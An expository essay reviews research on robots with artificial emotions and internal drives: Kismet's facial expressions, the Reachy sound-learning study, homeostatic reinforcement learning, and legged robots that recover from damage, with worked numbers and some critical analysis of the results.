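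Neal and Timmis knew they had to defend the word "fear". They set aside theories that require self-awareness and the ability to report feelings, since their robot had neither, and chose a theory dating back to Aristotle in which beliefs about the world evoke emotions. On this view, the robot believes that a nearby object poses a risk of collision, and the hormone release puts the whole controller into a state of fear. They admitted that they were not entirely comfortable calling the state of a few artificial neurons a belief. This is a serious problem, because the network takes in distances and puts out wheel speeds, and nothing in it represents a future collision.

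The equation also predicts the robot's behaviour better than the word "timid" does. The robot went as close to a wall as the one without a hormone, though one would expect a timid robot to keep its distance. The equation also explains why the robot spun when trapped, which looked like panic. Its blocked sensors kept releasing hormone, which multiplied the readings from those same sensors more and more until the wheels reached full speed.

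Avila-García and Cañamero more cautiously presented fear and aggression as an observer's interpretations. One hormone produced both, so there was no separate "fear" signal. Cañamero later described the prey robot's "apprehension" as a simple model of what underlies anxiety. Moving from "apprehension" to "anxiety" is harmless if it only suggests which animal behaviour to compare with the robot's, but an apprehensive animal and an anxious one may well feel different.

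"Pleasure" is the most debatable label, because the three fixed settings of α are simply weights on what the robot sees. The word does add a hypothesis about animals, that liking something can help an animal survive even when the liking does not track its needs. The experiment with the Nao shows that such a signal can be useful in a particular arena, but testing whether animal pleasure works the same way would require studying animals.

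Cañamero's claims are mostly conditional in this way. She thinks robots are good for testing theories of emotion because researchers can isolate a few variables, put rival hypotheses into the same machine and compare the resulting behaviour. In her view, a system that performs some of the functions Frijda assigned to emotions can be said to have emotions, in part, "from a functional point of view". She also asks what entitles a roboticist to call a component an amygdala, after the brain region involved in fear, and how misleading the word might be. She regards human pleasure as much more complex than a signal that a need has been met.

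Cañamero goes further when she compares robots with other models. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon distinguished between a program that predicts how a system will behave, such as a weather forecast, and an object that has a few key features of the system and obeys the same laws. His example of such an object was an artificial satellite, which is a real moon rather than an imitation of one. Cañamero puts computational models of emotion in the first category and autonomous robots like hers in the second. Her classification is reasonable for competition, since one Lego robot really does block another's way, but it is harder to accept for emotion. Everyone agrees that orbiting a planet makes a satellite a moon, but there is no similar agreement about what makes a state an emotion.

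## Kismet and other robots that show their needs to people

Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. The tortoises, the Lego robots and the Nao had to travel to whatever they needed, but Kismet was a head without wheels or arms. It had drives for company, toys and rest, and it depended on people to read its face and supply the company and toys.

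*Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) describes a robot head about one and a half times the size of an adult's, with four cameras and a microphone on each ear. It could make 21 independent movements, 15 of them with its eyelids, eyebrows, lips, ears and other features.

### Too little, enough and too much

Each of Kismet's drives was a number between a negative and a positive limit, and the drive was satisfied when the number was in the middle of that range. Without the right stimulus, the number rose by itself into an under-stimulated range. If the stimulus was too intense, the number fell into an overwhelmed range. To satisfy Kismet, a person therefore had to provide the right stimulus without making it too intense.

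The social drive was the robot's need to interact with people. When it was under-stimulated, the robot tended to seek face-to-face contact, and when someone moved too much or came too close to its eyes, the robot tended to avoid contact. The stimulation drive worked the same way for toys. Breazeal and Scassellati, in *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, call the two extremes of the social drive "lonely" and "asocial", and those of the stimulation drive "bored" and "confused". The fatigue drive built up while the robot was awake. When it passed a threshold, the robot "slept" and shut out its surroundings.

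Unlike the weighted sum of deficits, Kismet's program had to distinguish too little stimulation from too much, because the two call for opposite responses from a person. Both made the robot's state more negative, but too little stimulation lowered its arousal and too much raised it.

The upper limit had a practical basis, since Kismet's vision worked better at some distances than at others. Breazeal (2002), in *Regulation and Entrainment in Human–Robot Interaction*, mentions earlier experiments in which the robot's expressions drew people to a distance that suited its image processing. The lower limit had no such basis, because when nobody came, a number rose but the motors and computers kept working as before. Sleep also returned all three drives to the middle of their ranges. Breazeal included this for times when the surroundings offered nothing, but it meant that sleep could reset Kismet's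 social drive without any human contact.

### From a toy to a frightened face

When nobody has played with Kismet for some time, its stimulation drive drifts into the under-stimulated range, so arousal is low and the face looks bored. If someone then moves a bright toy gently in front of the cameras, the program detects the toy by combining colour, size, motion and distance. It classes the toy as desired because it is serving the stimulation drive, which starts to return to the middle of its range. If the program were serving the social drive instead, it would class the same toy as undesired, and Kismet might look disgusted.

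Then the person waves the toy faster and closer, and the program reclassifies it as a threat. It appraises the threat on arousal (how stirring the event is), valence (how good or bad it is) and stance (whether to approach or withdraw), each on a scale from −1,250 to 1,250. The designer chose the values for a threatening toy by hand, setting arousal to 1,200 and both valence and stance to −1,000.

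Praise, success at a task and the state of each drive contribute numbers on the same three scales. An early version of the program averaged all of them, which failed when the robot was tired. If fatigue contributes an arousal of −1,000 and the toy contributes 1,200, the average is 100, which is close to neutral, and the robot does not protect itself. In the later version, each emotion's average includes only the contributions that fit its profile, so the average for fear includes the 1,200 but not the −1,000. The emotions then compete, and the strongest determines the robot's facial expression.

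The face is a blend of nine stored postures. For arousal, the program computes

α × (surprised posture) + (1 − α) × (tired posture)

and it treats valence and stance similarly. If α rises evenly along the scale, an arousal of 1,200 gives an α of 0.98, so the ears perk up and the eyes widen almost as far as they can. Extra postures for fear, anger and disgust contribute when the three numbers are close to those emotions.

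Each emotion changes Kismet's face at a lower threshold than its behaviour, so the person with the toy sees a frightened face before Kismet closes its eyes and turns away. According to Breazeal, people typically realise that something is wrong and back off. The fear fades within seconds, and once the toy is moving gently again, the stimulation drive returns to its satisfied range. Kismet thus uses the same three numbers for both functions of emotion that Arbib and Fellous distinguished, communication and the organisation of behaviour.

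### Did people adjust to the robot?

This loop works only if people read the face correctly. Breazeal showed pictures of seven expressions to 17 people, 12 of them children, who chose the best label for each from a list of ten. Their accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for fear to 83 per cent for sorrow, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The low score for fear matters because that expression should make someone stop. Seven people also watched videos that showed posture and movement, and six of them recognised fear.

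In another study, five women, one of whom already knew Kismet well, spoke to the robot in several languages to praise, scold or soothe it or get its attention. They signalled when they thought it had understood them. The software classified tone of voice from features such as pitch and loudness, and in a separate test it classified 82 per cent of 371 recordings correctly. All the women repeated themselves with variations until the robot's expression changed. When one of them asked "Who's the pretty robot?" and Kismet looked sad, she said "Oh no" and praised it again in a high, excited voice, and it smiled. Another made Kismet lower its head by scolding it, then kept scolding in a lower and lower voice until it frowned.

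Breazeal also asked four untrained people, aged 12 to 28, to hold a pretend conversation with Kismet, which answered in babble. The robot needed a pause of at least half a second before taking its turn, about twice as long as an adult needs. At first people spoke in long phrases and expected an immediate answer, and the robot often interrupted them. They gradually used shorter phrases, waited longer and watched for the raised eyebrows or forward lean that meant it was their turn. For one participant, the stretches between disturbances lasted 7 seconds, then 21, then 44, and the last had reached 37 when the session ended. On average, 82.5 per cent of turns went smoothly.

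People clearly adjusted to Kismet, often within a minute or two, but these studies are weaker evidence for the whole loop. They recorded expressions, utterances and timing but not drive levels, so they do not show that a person's response brought a drive back into range. They also did not compare Kismet with a version whose face stayed still or moved at random. Some people might have slowed down anyway after a few interruptions.

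### Regulation through a caregiver

Kismet's homeostatic loop relied largely on a person to meet its needs for company and toys. The tortoise's loop also depended on its surroundings, but a person, unlike a lamp or a charger, can get bored or misread a signal.

Breazeal and Scassellati took the arrangement from research on infants. A mother keeps doing what she is doing if her baby looks content, and tries something livelier if the baby loses interest. They cite experiments Kaye published in 1979 as evidence that the mother supplies most of the meaning at first. A very young baby does not know what effect its cries will have, but because its mother treats them as requests and responds consistently, it gradually learns to use different cries for different purposes.

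Breazeal hoped that Kismet would learn in this way too. As of 2003 it did not yet learn from its exchanges with people, and its designers had decided which face went with which state. An infant also depends on people more seriously than Kismet did, since it will starve if nobody feeds it.

### A robot that babbles for a drink

A more recent experiment left the meaning of the signals open. Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*, used a simulated version of Reachy, a robot with arms and antennae, on a laptop. It had three internal needs, thirst, hunger and curiosity, each with a set point of 0.5. After *t* time steps without the matching object, the level of a need was

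level = 0.5 × e^(−t/τ)

where τ was 10 for thirst, 12 for hunger and 8 for curiosity. If the robot last received all three objects five steps ago, its deficits are about 0.20 for thirst, 0.17 for hunger and 0.23 for curiosity. The program then acts on curiosity, because it follows the largest-deficit rule.

Reachy expressed the need by uttering "bada", "paba" or "wada", and the participant answered by pressing a key to offer a drink, a cookie or a teddy bear. The sounds had no meaning at the start, so the robot and the participant had to settle on a code together. The program kept a score for each pairing of need and sound, raising it when the robot got the right object and lowering it when it got the wrong one. Meanwhile, the participant tried to work out which object went with which sound.

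Reachy looked down, lowered its antennae and beeped sadly after a wrong object, and beeped cheerfully and made a gesture after a right one. The researchers varied whether each need had its own gesture or the robot picked one at random. They also varied whether Reachy always chose the highest-scoring sound or tried a random one a tenth of the time. Each of the 28 participants, recruited at the University of Gothenburg, did 25 trials under all four combinations, and the researchers left out the first trial of each. A right object counted as 1 and a wrong one as −1, so random guessing would average about −0.33.

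| Gestures | Choice of sound | Mean score, first eight trials | Mean score, last eight trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per need | Always the best | −0.107 | 0.473 |
| One per need | Sometimes random | −0.196 | 0.304 |
| Random | Always the best | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| Random | Sometimes random | −0.036 | 0.259 |

In the last eight trials, participants chose the right object about 69 per cent of the time when each need had its own gesture, and about 61 per cent when the gestures were random. Heikkinen and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = .017). The F statistic they print, .488, does not fit that p-value, but 6.488 would fit both the p-value and the effect size, so a digit is probably missing. Using random sounds made no significant difference to the final scores.

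The separate gestures gave people no extra information, because the cheerful beep already told them they had picked the right object. The researchers propose that a distinct outcome for each correct answer engages a second, reward-related route of learning in the brain. The experiment did not test that explanation, but it shows that the form of a robot's display can affect how well people learn to meet its needs.

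As with Kismet, failure cost the robot nothing, and here the body was simulated as well.

### Should a robot look sad?

Several of the women who scolded Kismet were upset when the scolding worked. They stopped, looked at the experimenter with anguish and said they felt "terrible" or "guilty". Another participant told the robot "You seem alive" while praising it.

Kismet upset the women through a simple process. Its program classified a tone of voice as scolding, attached the low arousal and negative valence that its designers had assigned to scolding, and displayed the matching face. In print, Breazeal puts "emotion" in quotation marks when she draws an analogy with animals, but the women had no such reminder. She also thought it important for people to treat Kismet as fully socially responsive "before it is genuinely so", because infants develop with adults who treat them that way.

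Such robots may lead people to attribute feelings to them without good reason. When an animal looks distressed in the way a child does, the resemblance is some evidence that it feels something similar. Kismet's resemblance to an infant is much weaker evidence, because its designers chose it for its effect on adults. People would probably also apologize to a program that displayed the same sad face at random times.

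Defenders of expressive robots can reply that the expressions are useful. In *Moving Up the Food Chain*, Arkin writes that emotions could help a robot survive and help it interact with people. He thinks the second role arises mainly from a limitation of people, whom roboticists cannot reprogram. Arbib and Fellous point out that a scream carries very little information but has a large effect on those who hear it. According to Time's *The Machine Nurturer*, a computer attached to Kismet displayed its three drives as bar graphs. The graphs were presumably more exact than the face, but a visitor would have needed someone to explain them and would have been unlikely to feel guilty on seeing them.

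The reply is a good reason to build expressive robots, but it does not justify everything people read into them. Kismet's frightened face depends on the program's appraisal of the toy, so a person who sees it can correctly conclude that the toy is too close. But the face would bring help whether or not the robot felt anything, so its success in bringing help is not evidence that Kismet is suffering.

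A display can be useful without arousing pity. People took Kismet's raised eyebrows as a cue to speak, and the expression didn't suggest that the robot would be hurt if they stayed silent. Only one of the 28 participants in the Reachy study mentioned feeling guilty towards the robot, yet participants still learned better when its gestures were distinct. That count comes from a single open question about how it felt to take part, so others may have felt guilty without mentioning it. Eleven said that the task was confusing, and some complained that "bada" and "paba" sounded too much alike.

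## Agents that learn by reducing their own deficits

Reachy's program learned which sounds to use by raising a score after a right object and lowering it after a wrong one. Computer scientists call this approach reinforcement learning. An agent observes its state, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many trials it improves its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away counts as 7.29.

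In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state. Suppose one estimate is 2, the action brings a reward of 1, and the best estimate in the next state is 5. With a discount factor of 0.9 for future rewards, the agent calculates a new value of 1 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.5. If the learning rate is 0.1, it moves its estimate a tenth of the way there, from 2 to 2.35.

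Programmers usually base an agent's reward on something in the outside world, such as reaching the exit of a maze. Some researchers instead calculate it from the agent's own deficits, so the same meal brings a larger reward when the agent is hungry than when it is full.

### Reward as a fall in the drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat an animal's internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity. The drive D is the distance from that point to the set point. If s is the set point of each quantity and h its current level, then

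D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = D before the outcome − D after it

When n and m are both 2, D is ordinary Euclidean distance. (The paper gives this as the case where both are 1, but those values produce the plain sum of deficits.)

Suppose an agent has a food deficit of 3 and a water deficit of 4. D is the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. If the agent eats enough to remove the food deficit, D falls to 4 and the reward is 1. If it had not been thirsty, D would have fallen from 3 to 0 and the reward would have been 3. With a plain sum of deficits, the reward would be 3 in both cases. Animals seem to be more like the Euclidean agent, since a strong need tends to suppress interest in things that satisfy other needs. Keramati and Gutkin mention, for example, that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

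When there is only one deficit, Euclidean distance makes each unit of food worth the same however hungry the agent is. To avoid this, Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and m larger than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive from a single deficit is the deficit squared. A unit of food is then worth 5 when the deficit is 3, but only 1 when the deficit is 1. The agent also avoids risk, because a steady deficit of 2 gives a drive of 4, while an even chance of a deficit of 0 or 4 gives an average drive of 8.

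The formula also penalises overshooting. With the squared drive and a deficit of 3, a meal of 3 units brings a reward of 9, a meal of 6 brings 0, and a meal of 8 brings −16. Earlier models mostly multiplied the size of the outcome by the level of deprivation, so a larger meal always brought more reward.

### When seeking reward keeps deviations small

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that the policy that collects the most reward is also the one that keeps the agent closest to its set point over time. The proof is short. When the agent passes through an intermediate state, that state's drive enters the total twice. It is subtracted at the end of one step and added back at the start of the next, by which time the discount factor γ has shrunk it. If the path ends at the set point, the sum comes to

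total discounted reward = D at the start − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The agent cannot change the drive it starts with, so if γ is less than 1, it can increase the total reward only by reducing the total drive.

For example, an agent might start with a drive of 5 and have three steps to act, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. If it goes straight to the set point and stays there, its total reward is 5. If its drive instead rises to 8, stays there for a step and then drops to 0, the rewards are −3, 0 and 8, which total 3.48 after discounting. The formula gives the same figure, since the discounted drive totals 8 + 7.2 = 15.2, and subtracting a tenth of that from the initial 5 leaves 3.48.

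Without discounting, both routes are worth 5, so the agent has no reason to avoid nearly starving before it eats. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that discounting is necessary for internal stability, and that this may be why animals discount the future. That conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An agent that lost points equal to its drive after each step would lose 16 on the second route and nothing on the first, so it would prefer the first even without discounting.

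The theorem describes the best policy but doesn't show whether an agent can survive long enough to learn it. An animal cannot learn from experience to avoid a body temperature above 45 degrees, for example, because reaching it is fatal. Keramati and Gutkin reply that an agent choosing at random is unlikely to go the wrong way many times in a row, and that each wrong step makes the next less likely. They simulated 100,000 agents that began 30 units from the set point and moved one unit at a time. Over 1,500 trials, the agents moved toward the set point on average, and none strayed more than 61 units from it.

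At least one agent doubled its initial deviation, however, and a lethal limit of 60 would have killed it. The argument holds only if an agent must take many small steps to reach a lethal state, so it would not apply to a poison that kills an animal in one mouthful.

### What the simulations reproduced

Keramati and Gutkin compared the theory with two sets of published animal data. They produced simulated curves with much the same shape as the animals' but reported no statistical measure of fit.

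The first came from rats that received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

Theories in which animals act only to correct a deficit, such as Hull's account of drives, do not easily explain this, because the rats had no deficit when the cue appeared. In the simulation, the agent could respond to the cue by starting to warm up or by doing nothing, and the program added up the discounted changes in drive over the next 24 hours. Warming up led to a smaller deviation once the alcohol took effect, so the agent came to prefer it. The agent learned only when to warm up, since the response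 was already one of its two options.

McFarland, who later worked on the Brussels arena, ran the second experiment. Thirsty animals learned to press a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. The first group began pressing the yellow key, then stopped as they became less thirsty. The second group never made a habit of pressing it, although the water in their stomachs would have reduced their deficit just as well.

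To reproduce this, Keramati and Gutkin had to separate reward from the actual fall in the deficit. Their agent calculates reward from a taste-based estimate of that fall, while its internal state changes according to what it absorbs. It therefore gets no reward from water it cannot taste, but it does get one from a calorie-free sweetener, because the taste leads it to overestimate the sweetener's effect. The theorem holds only if the estimates are right on average.

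They model very tasty food by adding a constant T to the reward. If the drive is the squared deviation and a meal provides K units, this has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With a T of 8 and a meal of 2 units, the agent eats as though it needed 2 units more than it does. It would also eat this way if it underestimated its own level by 2 units, so someone who saw only its eating could not tell whether it had a higher set point, a faulty sensor or a preference for tasty food.

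Later researchers extended the theory to other nutrients. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to dopamine activity in animals that crave salt. Dopamine is a chemical involved in reward learning.

### Gadanho and Hallam's emotional robots

Roboticists had linked reward to internal states well before this. *Robot Learning Driven by Emotions* (Gadanho and Hallam, 2001) compared robots with and without an emotion system in a simulated arena with obstacles and energy sources. The robots had to maintain their energy while learning which of a few ready-made behaviours to use.

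In Gadanho and Hallam's controller, the emotion system supplied the learning algorithm's reward, calculated from sensor readings and internal values. A marked change in the emotional state also triggered a new choice of behaviour. An agent in a maze made of squares can choose again each time it enters a new square, but a robot in continuous space needs some other rule for when to choose. If it chooses too often, no behaviour has time to work, and if it waits too long, it may go on pushing against a wall.

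Gadanho (2003) reports in *Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task* that the emotional controller had done better than more traditional approaches in these earlier experiments. She then tested it on a slightly harder version of the task against a controller that kept both functions but had no explicit emotions. The new controller tracked three variables: energy, "welfare" (freedom from collisions) and "activity". Each had a target range and, as with Bryson's latch, a variable that had dropped out of its range did not count as recovered until it reached its optimal level.

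Reward depended on the overall state of the robot's variables, with a bonus when one entered its target range and a smaller penalty when one left it. For instance, if energy recovered while the other two variables were on target, the reward was 0.6 for the good overall state plus 1 for the recovery. Unlike Keramati and Gutkin's agent, the robot therefore kept receiving reward when nothing was changing.

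Gadanho ran each controller 100 times for three million steps and averaged the last 500,000. A third controller picked behaviours at random.

| Controller | Mean energy (0 to 1) | Steps with collisions | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion model | 0.54 | 2.14% | 1.98 |
| Three variables | 0.61 | 1.21% | 1.68 |
| Random choice | 0.02 | 3.74% | 0.83 |

The random robot was nearly always out of energy, so learning clearly made a large difference. But that robot had neither emotions nor learning, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of emotions. The other two rows are more informative. When Gadanho replaced the emotion model with three variables and a set of thresholds, the robot kept more energy and collided less, although it covered less ground. She regards the new system as an abstraction of the emotional one, and likens reaching a target to happiness and losing it to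 sadness. Even so, the robot benefited from a suitable reward and well-timed interruptions without a model of emotions.

The robots also had to learn to combine their three behaviours (avoiding obstacles, seeking light and following walls), because none of them was enough for charging. To charge, a robot had to bump into a light, which counted against its welfare, and then quickly turn round, because it absorbed energy only through the sensors on its back. After a few charges the light went out, and the robot had to find another one. Gadanho's reward helped the robot learn this sequence, because it included a small amount for detecting a change in the light and a larger amount when energy became available.

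### Bodies that run down while the agent waits

In the basic form of homeostatic learning, an agent whose internal state changes only when it acts does best to do nothing for ever once it has reached its set point. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of Keramati and Gutkin in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*. It applies more to the general theory than to the simulations, because in some of them the agent used up energy between meals.

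Laurencon and colleagues also object to dividing time into steps. If an agent discounts each action by the same factor, an action that takes an hour counts the same as one that takes a second. In their version, time is continuous and the body keeps changing no matter what the agent does. The agent's state can change through the body's own processes, the agent's actions, the passing of time (such as nightfall or ageing) and chance. The agent also gets tired, and when it is too tired it must rest before it can perform certain actions.

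The agent starts without knowing how its body or surroundings work. It observes only how far each quantity is from its set point, so it has something like a hunger signal but no reading of its blood sugar or of the ideal level. A neural network learns how these deviations change, and the agent uses what it has learned to choose actions that keep the total discounted drive low. Laurencon and colleagues show that the equivalence between seeking reward and reducing deviations still holds in continuous time. In their simulations, the agent learned behavior that helped it survive.

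Unlike some earlier roboticists, they chose not to give scarce resources extra weight in the drive. An agent that learns where food is and how long it takes to reach can set out early without that weighting. Such learning also addresses Wawerla and Vaughan's complaint that rules based on deficits and cues ignore the length of the journey.

Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which agents with several needs balanced them when planning for the long term but favoured one when planning for the short term. The simulated robots in the 2023 study had a single need, energy, which they consumed at one of three rates. One version of the robot received reward only for reducing its energy deficit. Another also received a fixed amount of "pleasure" at each charging spot,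 and had to learn by trial how much energy and pleasure each spot provided.

Pleasure made the most difference to the robots with a slow metabolism. When survival was at risk, the robots ignored both pleasure and the ideal energy level. They learned to put survival first from the rewards, without a programmed rule, although this priority also depended on how Berto and colleagues had scaled pleasure against energy.

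In 2024, *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applied the same kind of reward to eating habits over longer periods. The bodies in all these experiments were simulated.

### Whose goals are these?

Gadanho writes that calculating reward from the robot's own variables makes learning autonomous, or "independent of external influences". Moerland and colleagues attribute to Chentanez and others the more general argument that an animal's reward always comes from its own neural activity, so the critic that produces the reward is inside the organism. This might suggest that a robot that calculates its own reward has its own goals in the same sense that an animal does.

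However, calculating the reward inside the agent can't be enough to make the deficit its own. A programmer could give a video-game program an internal variable called "points", with a set point of 1,000, and reward every reduction in the deficit. Until the variable reached 1,000, the program would play exactly as it would for ordinary points. A programmer can rewrite almost any target as a set point this way, including one that matters only to the person who wants the program to win.

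The robots' needs also clearly reflect a designer's choices. Gadanho divided her variables into good and bad ranges after observing their values and making what she calls a "subjective qualitative appreciation" of the robot's situation. She weighted energy at 1, welfare at 0.6 and activity at 0.4 because she considered them important in that order.

Defenders can reply that people did not choose their own set points either, such as the temperature at which they start shivering. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution fixed both the set points and the exponents in the drive formula. Engineers can also let artificial evolution make such choices. In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues describe work by Damoulas and others that used a genetic algorithm to evolve how agents valued the effects of their actions on their bodies. Only a small fraction of the agents behaved stably enough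 to pass their values on.

The reply succeeds against the objection as stated. If a goal selected by something else could not be one's own, a thirsty person's thirst would not be their own. But evolution and designers select set points under different constraints. A designer can choose any number, but an animal that regulated its body temperature to 45°C would die. The set points of living animals therefore carry information about what their bodies need.

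One way to test a robot's set point is therefore to change it and see whether anything besides the score gets worse. If Gadanho had set the activity target at complete stillness, her robot would have been rewarded for resting whenever its energy allowed, without harm. If someone set a physical robot's energy target at empty, the robot would learn to keep its battery nearly flat and would eventually stop. Both variables play the same part in the formula, but only energy is something the robot needs regardless of its designer's choices. A flat battery still leaves the robot's learned network intact, however, and some researchers have proposed networks whose own functioning is at risk.

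Reward may also be less central to such a robot than it seems. Berto and colleagues train their robots with a reward based on changes in the drive. A trained robot picks its actions using the learned policy, which takes the current drive as an input but does not need a reward. If someone deleted the reward formula after training, the robot would still head for the charger when its energy was low. Laurencon and colleagues describe an animal's drive as a measure of its discomfort or negative affect. If that were also true of a robot, the trained robot would still have its discomfort without the formula. But if pleasure consisted in receiving reward, the robot would have lost its pleasure without any change in its behaviour.

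## Robots that model their own bodies and recover from damage

Gadanho's robot and Keramati and Gutkin's agent learned to look after bodies that were never damaged. If a robot loses a leg, the policy it has learned may stop working, and learning a new one by trial and error can take hundreds or thousands of tests on the physical machine. Josh Bongard, who worked on the problem at Cornell University with Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, told Scientific American that a planetary rover can't rely on so many trials because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. In 2006 the three described a four-legged robot that did most of its trial and error in a self-model, a model of its body that it used to predict the results of its movements.

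### Testing the movement that divides the models

The robot had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured the tilt of its main body. Its program had no description of how the parts fitted together. The robot made a random movement, recorded the tilt, and generated 15 candidate models, each a small physics simulation of a body with its parts arranged differently. It then varied the models at random and kept the variants that better predicted the recorded tilt.

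Next the program looked for the movement on which the models disagreed most. Suppose three models predict tilts of 5, 6 and 5 degrees for one movement, and −8, 2 and 15 degrees for another. Making the first movement would barely help the program choose between the models. If the robot makes the second and tilts by 14 degrees, the third model is roughly right and the program can discard the other two. After 16 rounds, the program used the best model to search for a gait in simulation while the robot stood still.

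For the damage test, Bongard and his colleagues removed the lower part of one leg. The program restarted from its best earlier model and could change only the lengths of the parts, so the problem was easier than working out the whole body. They compared the method with two baselines that also used 16 movements but chose them at random, and ran each version 30 times before the damage and 30 times after.

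| How the robot chose its movements | Correct arrangement of parts | Mean model error, intact | Mean error in length of damaged leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, modelling afterwards | 7 of 30 | 9.6 cm | 5.6 cm |
| At random, modelling after each one | 8 of 30 | 9.7 cm | 4.6 cm |
| By disagreement between models | 13 of 30 | 7.3 cm | 2.2 cm |

With 30 runs each, the difference between 8 and 13 correct arrangements could be due to chance, but the differences in error are too large for that, so choosing informative movements clearly helped. Still, more than half the runs ended with the wrong arrangement, and an error of 2.2 cm is large for a stump 9.7 cm long.

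The team tested walking with only the most successful of the 30 models. They used it to generate 30 gaits, which produced a clear forward trend on the physical robot, while 30 random behaviours did not. The distances differed from the model's predictions. After the damage, the robot found a different gait and kept moving forward. This shows that a robot with a good self-model can plan a new gait, but it does not show how often a robot would arrive at a good enough model by itself.

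### A re-test on six legs

Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) tried the method on a robot with six legs and 18 motors. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, they report that their version took about 250 minutes per run and found no working gait, even on the intact robot. Some of the robot's models of its own body were wrong. In other cases a gait worked in simulation but made the real robot fall over or go backwards, a problem that roboticists call the reality gap. Because they used a different robot and did only five runs per condition, the result does not refute the 2006 experiment, but it suggests that the method is fragile.

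Koos and colleagues' method uses a simulation of the intact robot as the self-model and never updates it. The robot tries a few simulated gaits in reality and records how far each result is from the prediction. A gait that works as predicted probably doesn't depend on the broken part. The program learns from these comparisons to estimate which untried gaits will also work as predicted, and searches among those for fast ones.

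The intact robot covered 78 cm in three seconds with a standard gait. After various kinds of damage, the same gait covered 0 to 26 cm. With 25 trials, which took about 20 minutes including computation, the new method found gaits that typically covered 30 to 65 cm. These gaits went 1.4 to 3.4 times as far as those found in the same number of trials by a simple local search, which has no self-model. The advantage was smallest, and not statistically significant, when the robot had lost a hind leg. About half the trials then tipped it over, and the program ignored them.

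### A map of gaits made before the accident

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) did most of the work before any damage occurred. They described each gait of a similar six-legged robot with 36 numbers, each with 21 possible values. That allows about 4 × 10⁴⁷ gaits, far too many to search after an accident.

They therefore sorted gaits by the proportion of time that each leg spends on the ground. With five possible proportions for each of six legs, there are 15,625 types of gait. The program began with 400 random gaits in a simulation of the intact robot and saved the fastest of each type. It then repeatedly picked a saved gait, changed some of its numbers, simulated the result, and saved it if it was the fastest of its type so far. After 40 million repetitions, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, it had a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted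 speed for each.

When the damaged robot tries a gait from the map, the program corrects its predictions for similar gaits as well. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity from nearby measurements and also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. After one trial, the correction is approximately

new prediction = map's prediction + similarity × (measured speed − speed predicted for the tried gait)

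Suppose the map predicts 0.38 metres per second for the first gait, but the robot reaches only 0.08. By the paper's formula, a gait that differs only in keeping one leg on the ground a quarter less of the time has a similarity to the first of about 0.75, so a prediction of 0.36 would fall to about 0.13. Another gait differs only in always holding up a leg that the first gait always kept on the ground. Its similarity is about 0.06, so a prediction of 0.35 would fall only to 0.33. The program tries this gait next, because it chooses the gait with the highest sum of predicted speed and a small bonus for uncertainty. If the leg held up is the missing one, the robot will probably walk well.

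The search stops when the best measured speed is at least 90 per cent of the highest remaining prediction. For example, if the robot's best gait has reached 0.31 and no remaining prediction exceeds 0.34, the robot keeps that gait. The speed needed to stop the search falls as trials lower the predictions.

Cully and colleagues ran the whole procedure 40 times in each of six conditions. Speeds are in metres per second, and speeds after the search are medians.

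| Condition | Standard gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed 8 gaits and 66 seconds. In nine runs out of ten it tried between 3 and 16 gaits and took between 24 and 134 seconds. It never regained its intact speed, but it was consistently much faster than with the standard gait.

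### How much of this is guidance?

Like the homeostat, this robot starts searching when a measured quantity crosses a threshold set by the user, and stops when a trial is good enough. Neither machine diagnoses the fault. But when a gait fails, the robot lowers the predicted speeds of similar gaits, whereas a failed setting on the homeostat had no effect on which setting it tried next. The robot can also rank poor gaits by speed, while Ashby complained that his machine had no partial success.

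Cully and colleagues measured what each part of their method contributed, using a simulated robot with one leg missing. After 17 trials, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second. A version that picked gaits from the map at random and kept the best reached 0.21. A version that used the same kind of statistical search without the map reached 0.04, which is no better than a damaged robot using the standard gait.

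Blind search did surprisingly well once the options were good. The map contains fast gaits of almost every type, and for any given leg, many of them hardly use it. The homeostat's settings were random, and few were good. If someone had filled its switches with settings already known to work for different environments, stepping through them blindly might have been enough.

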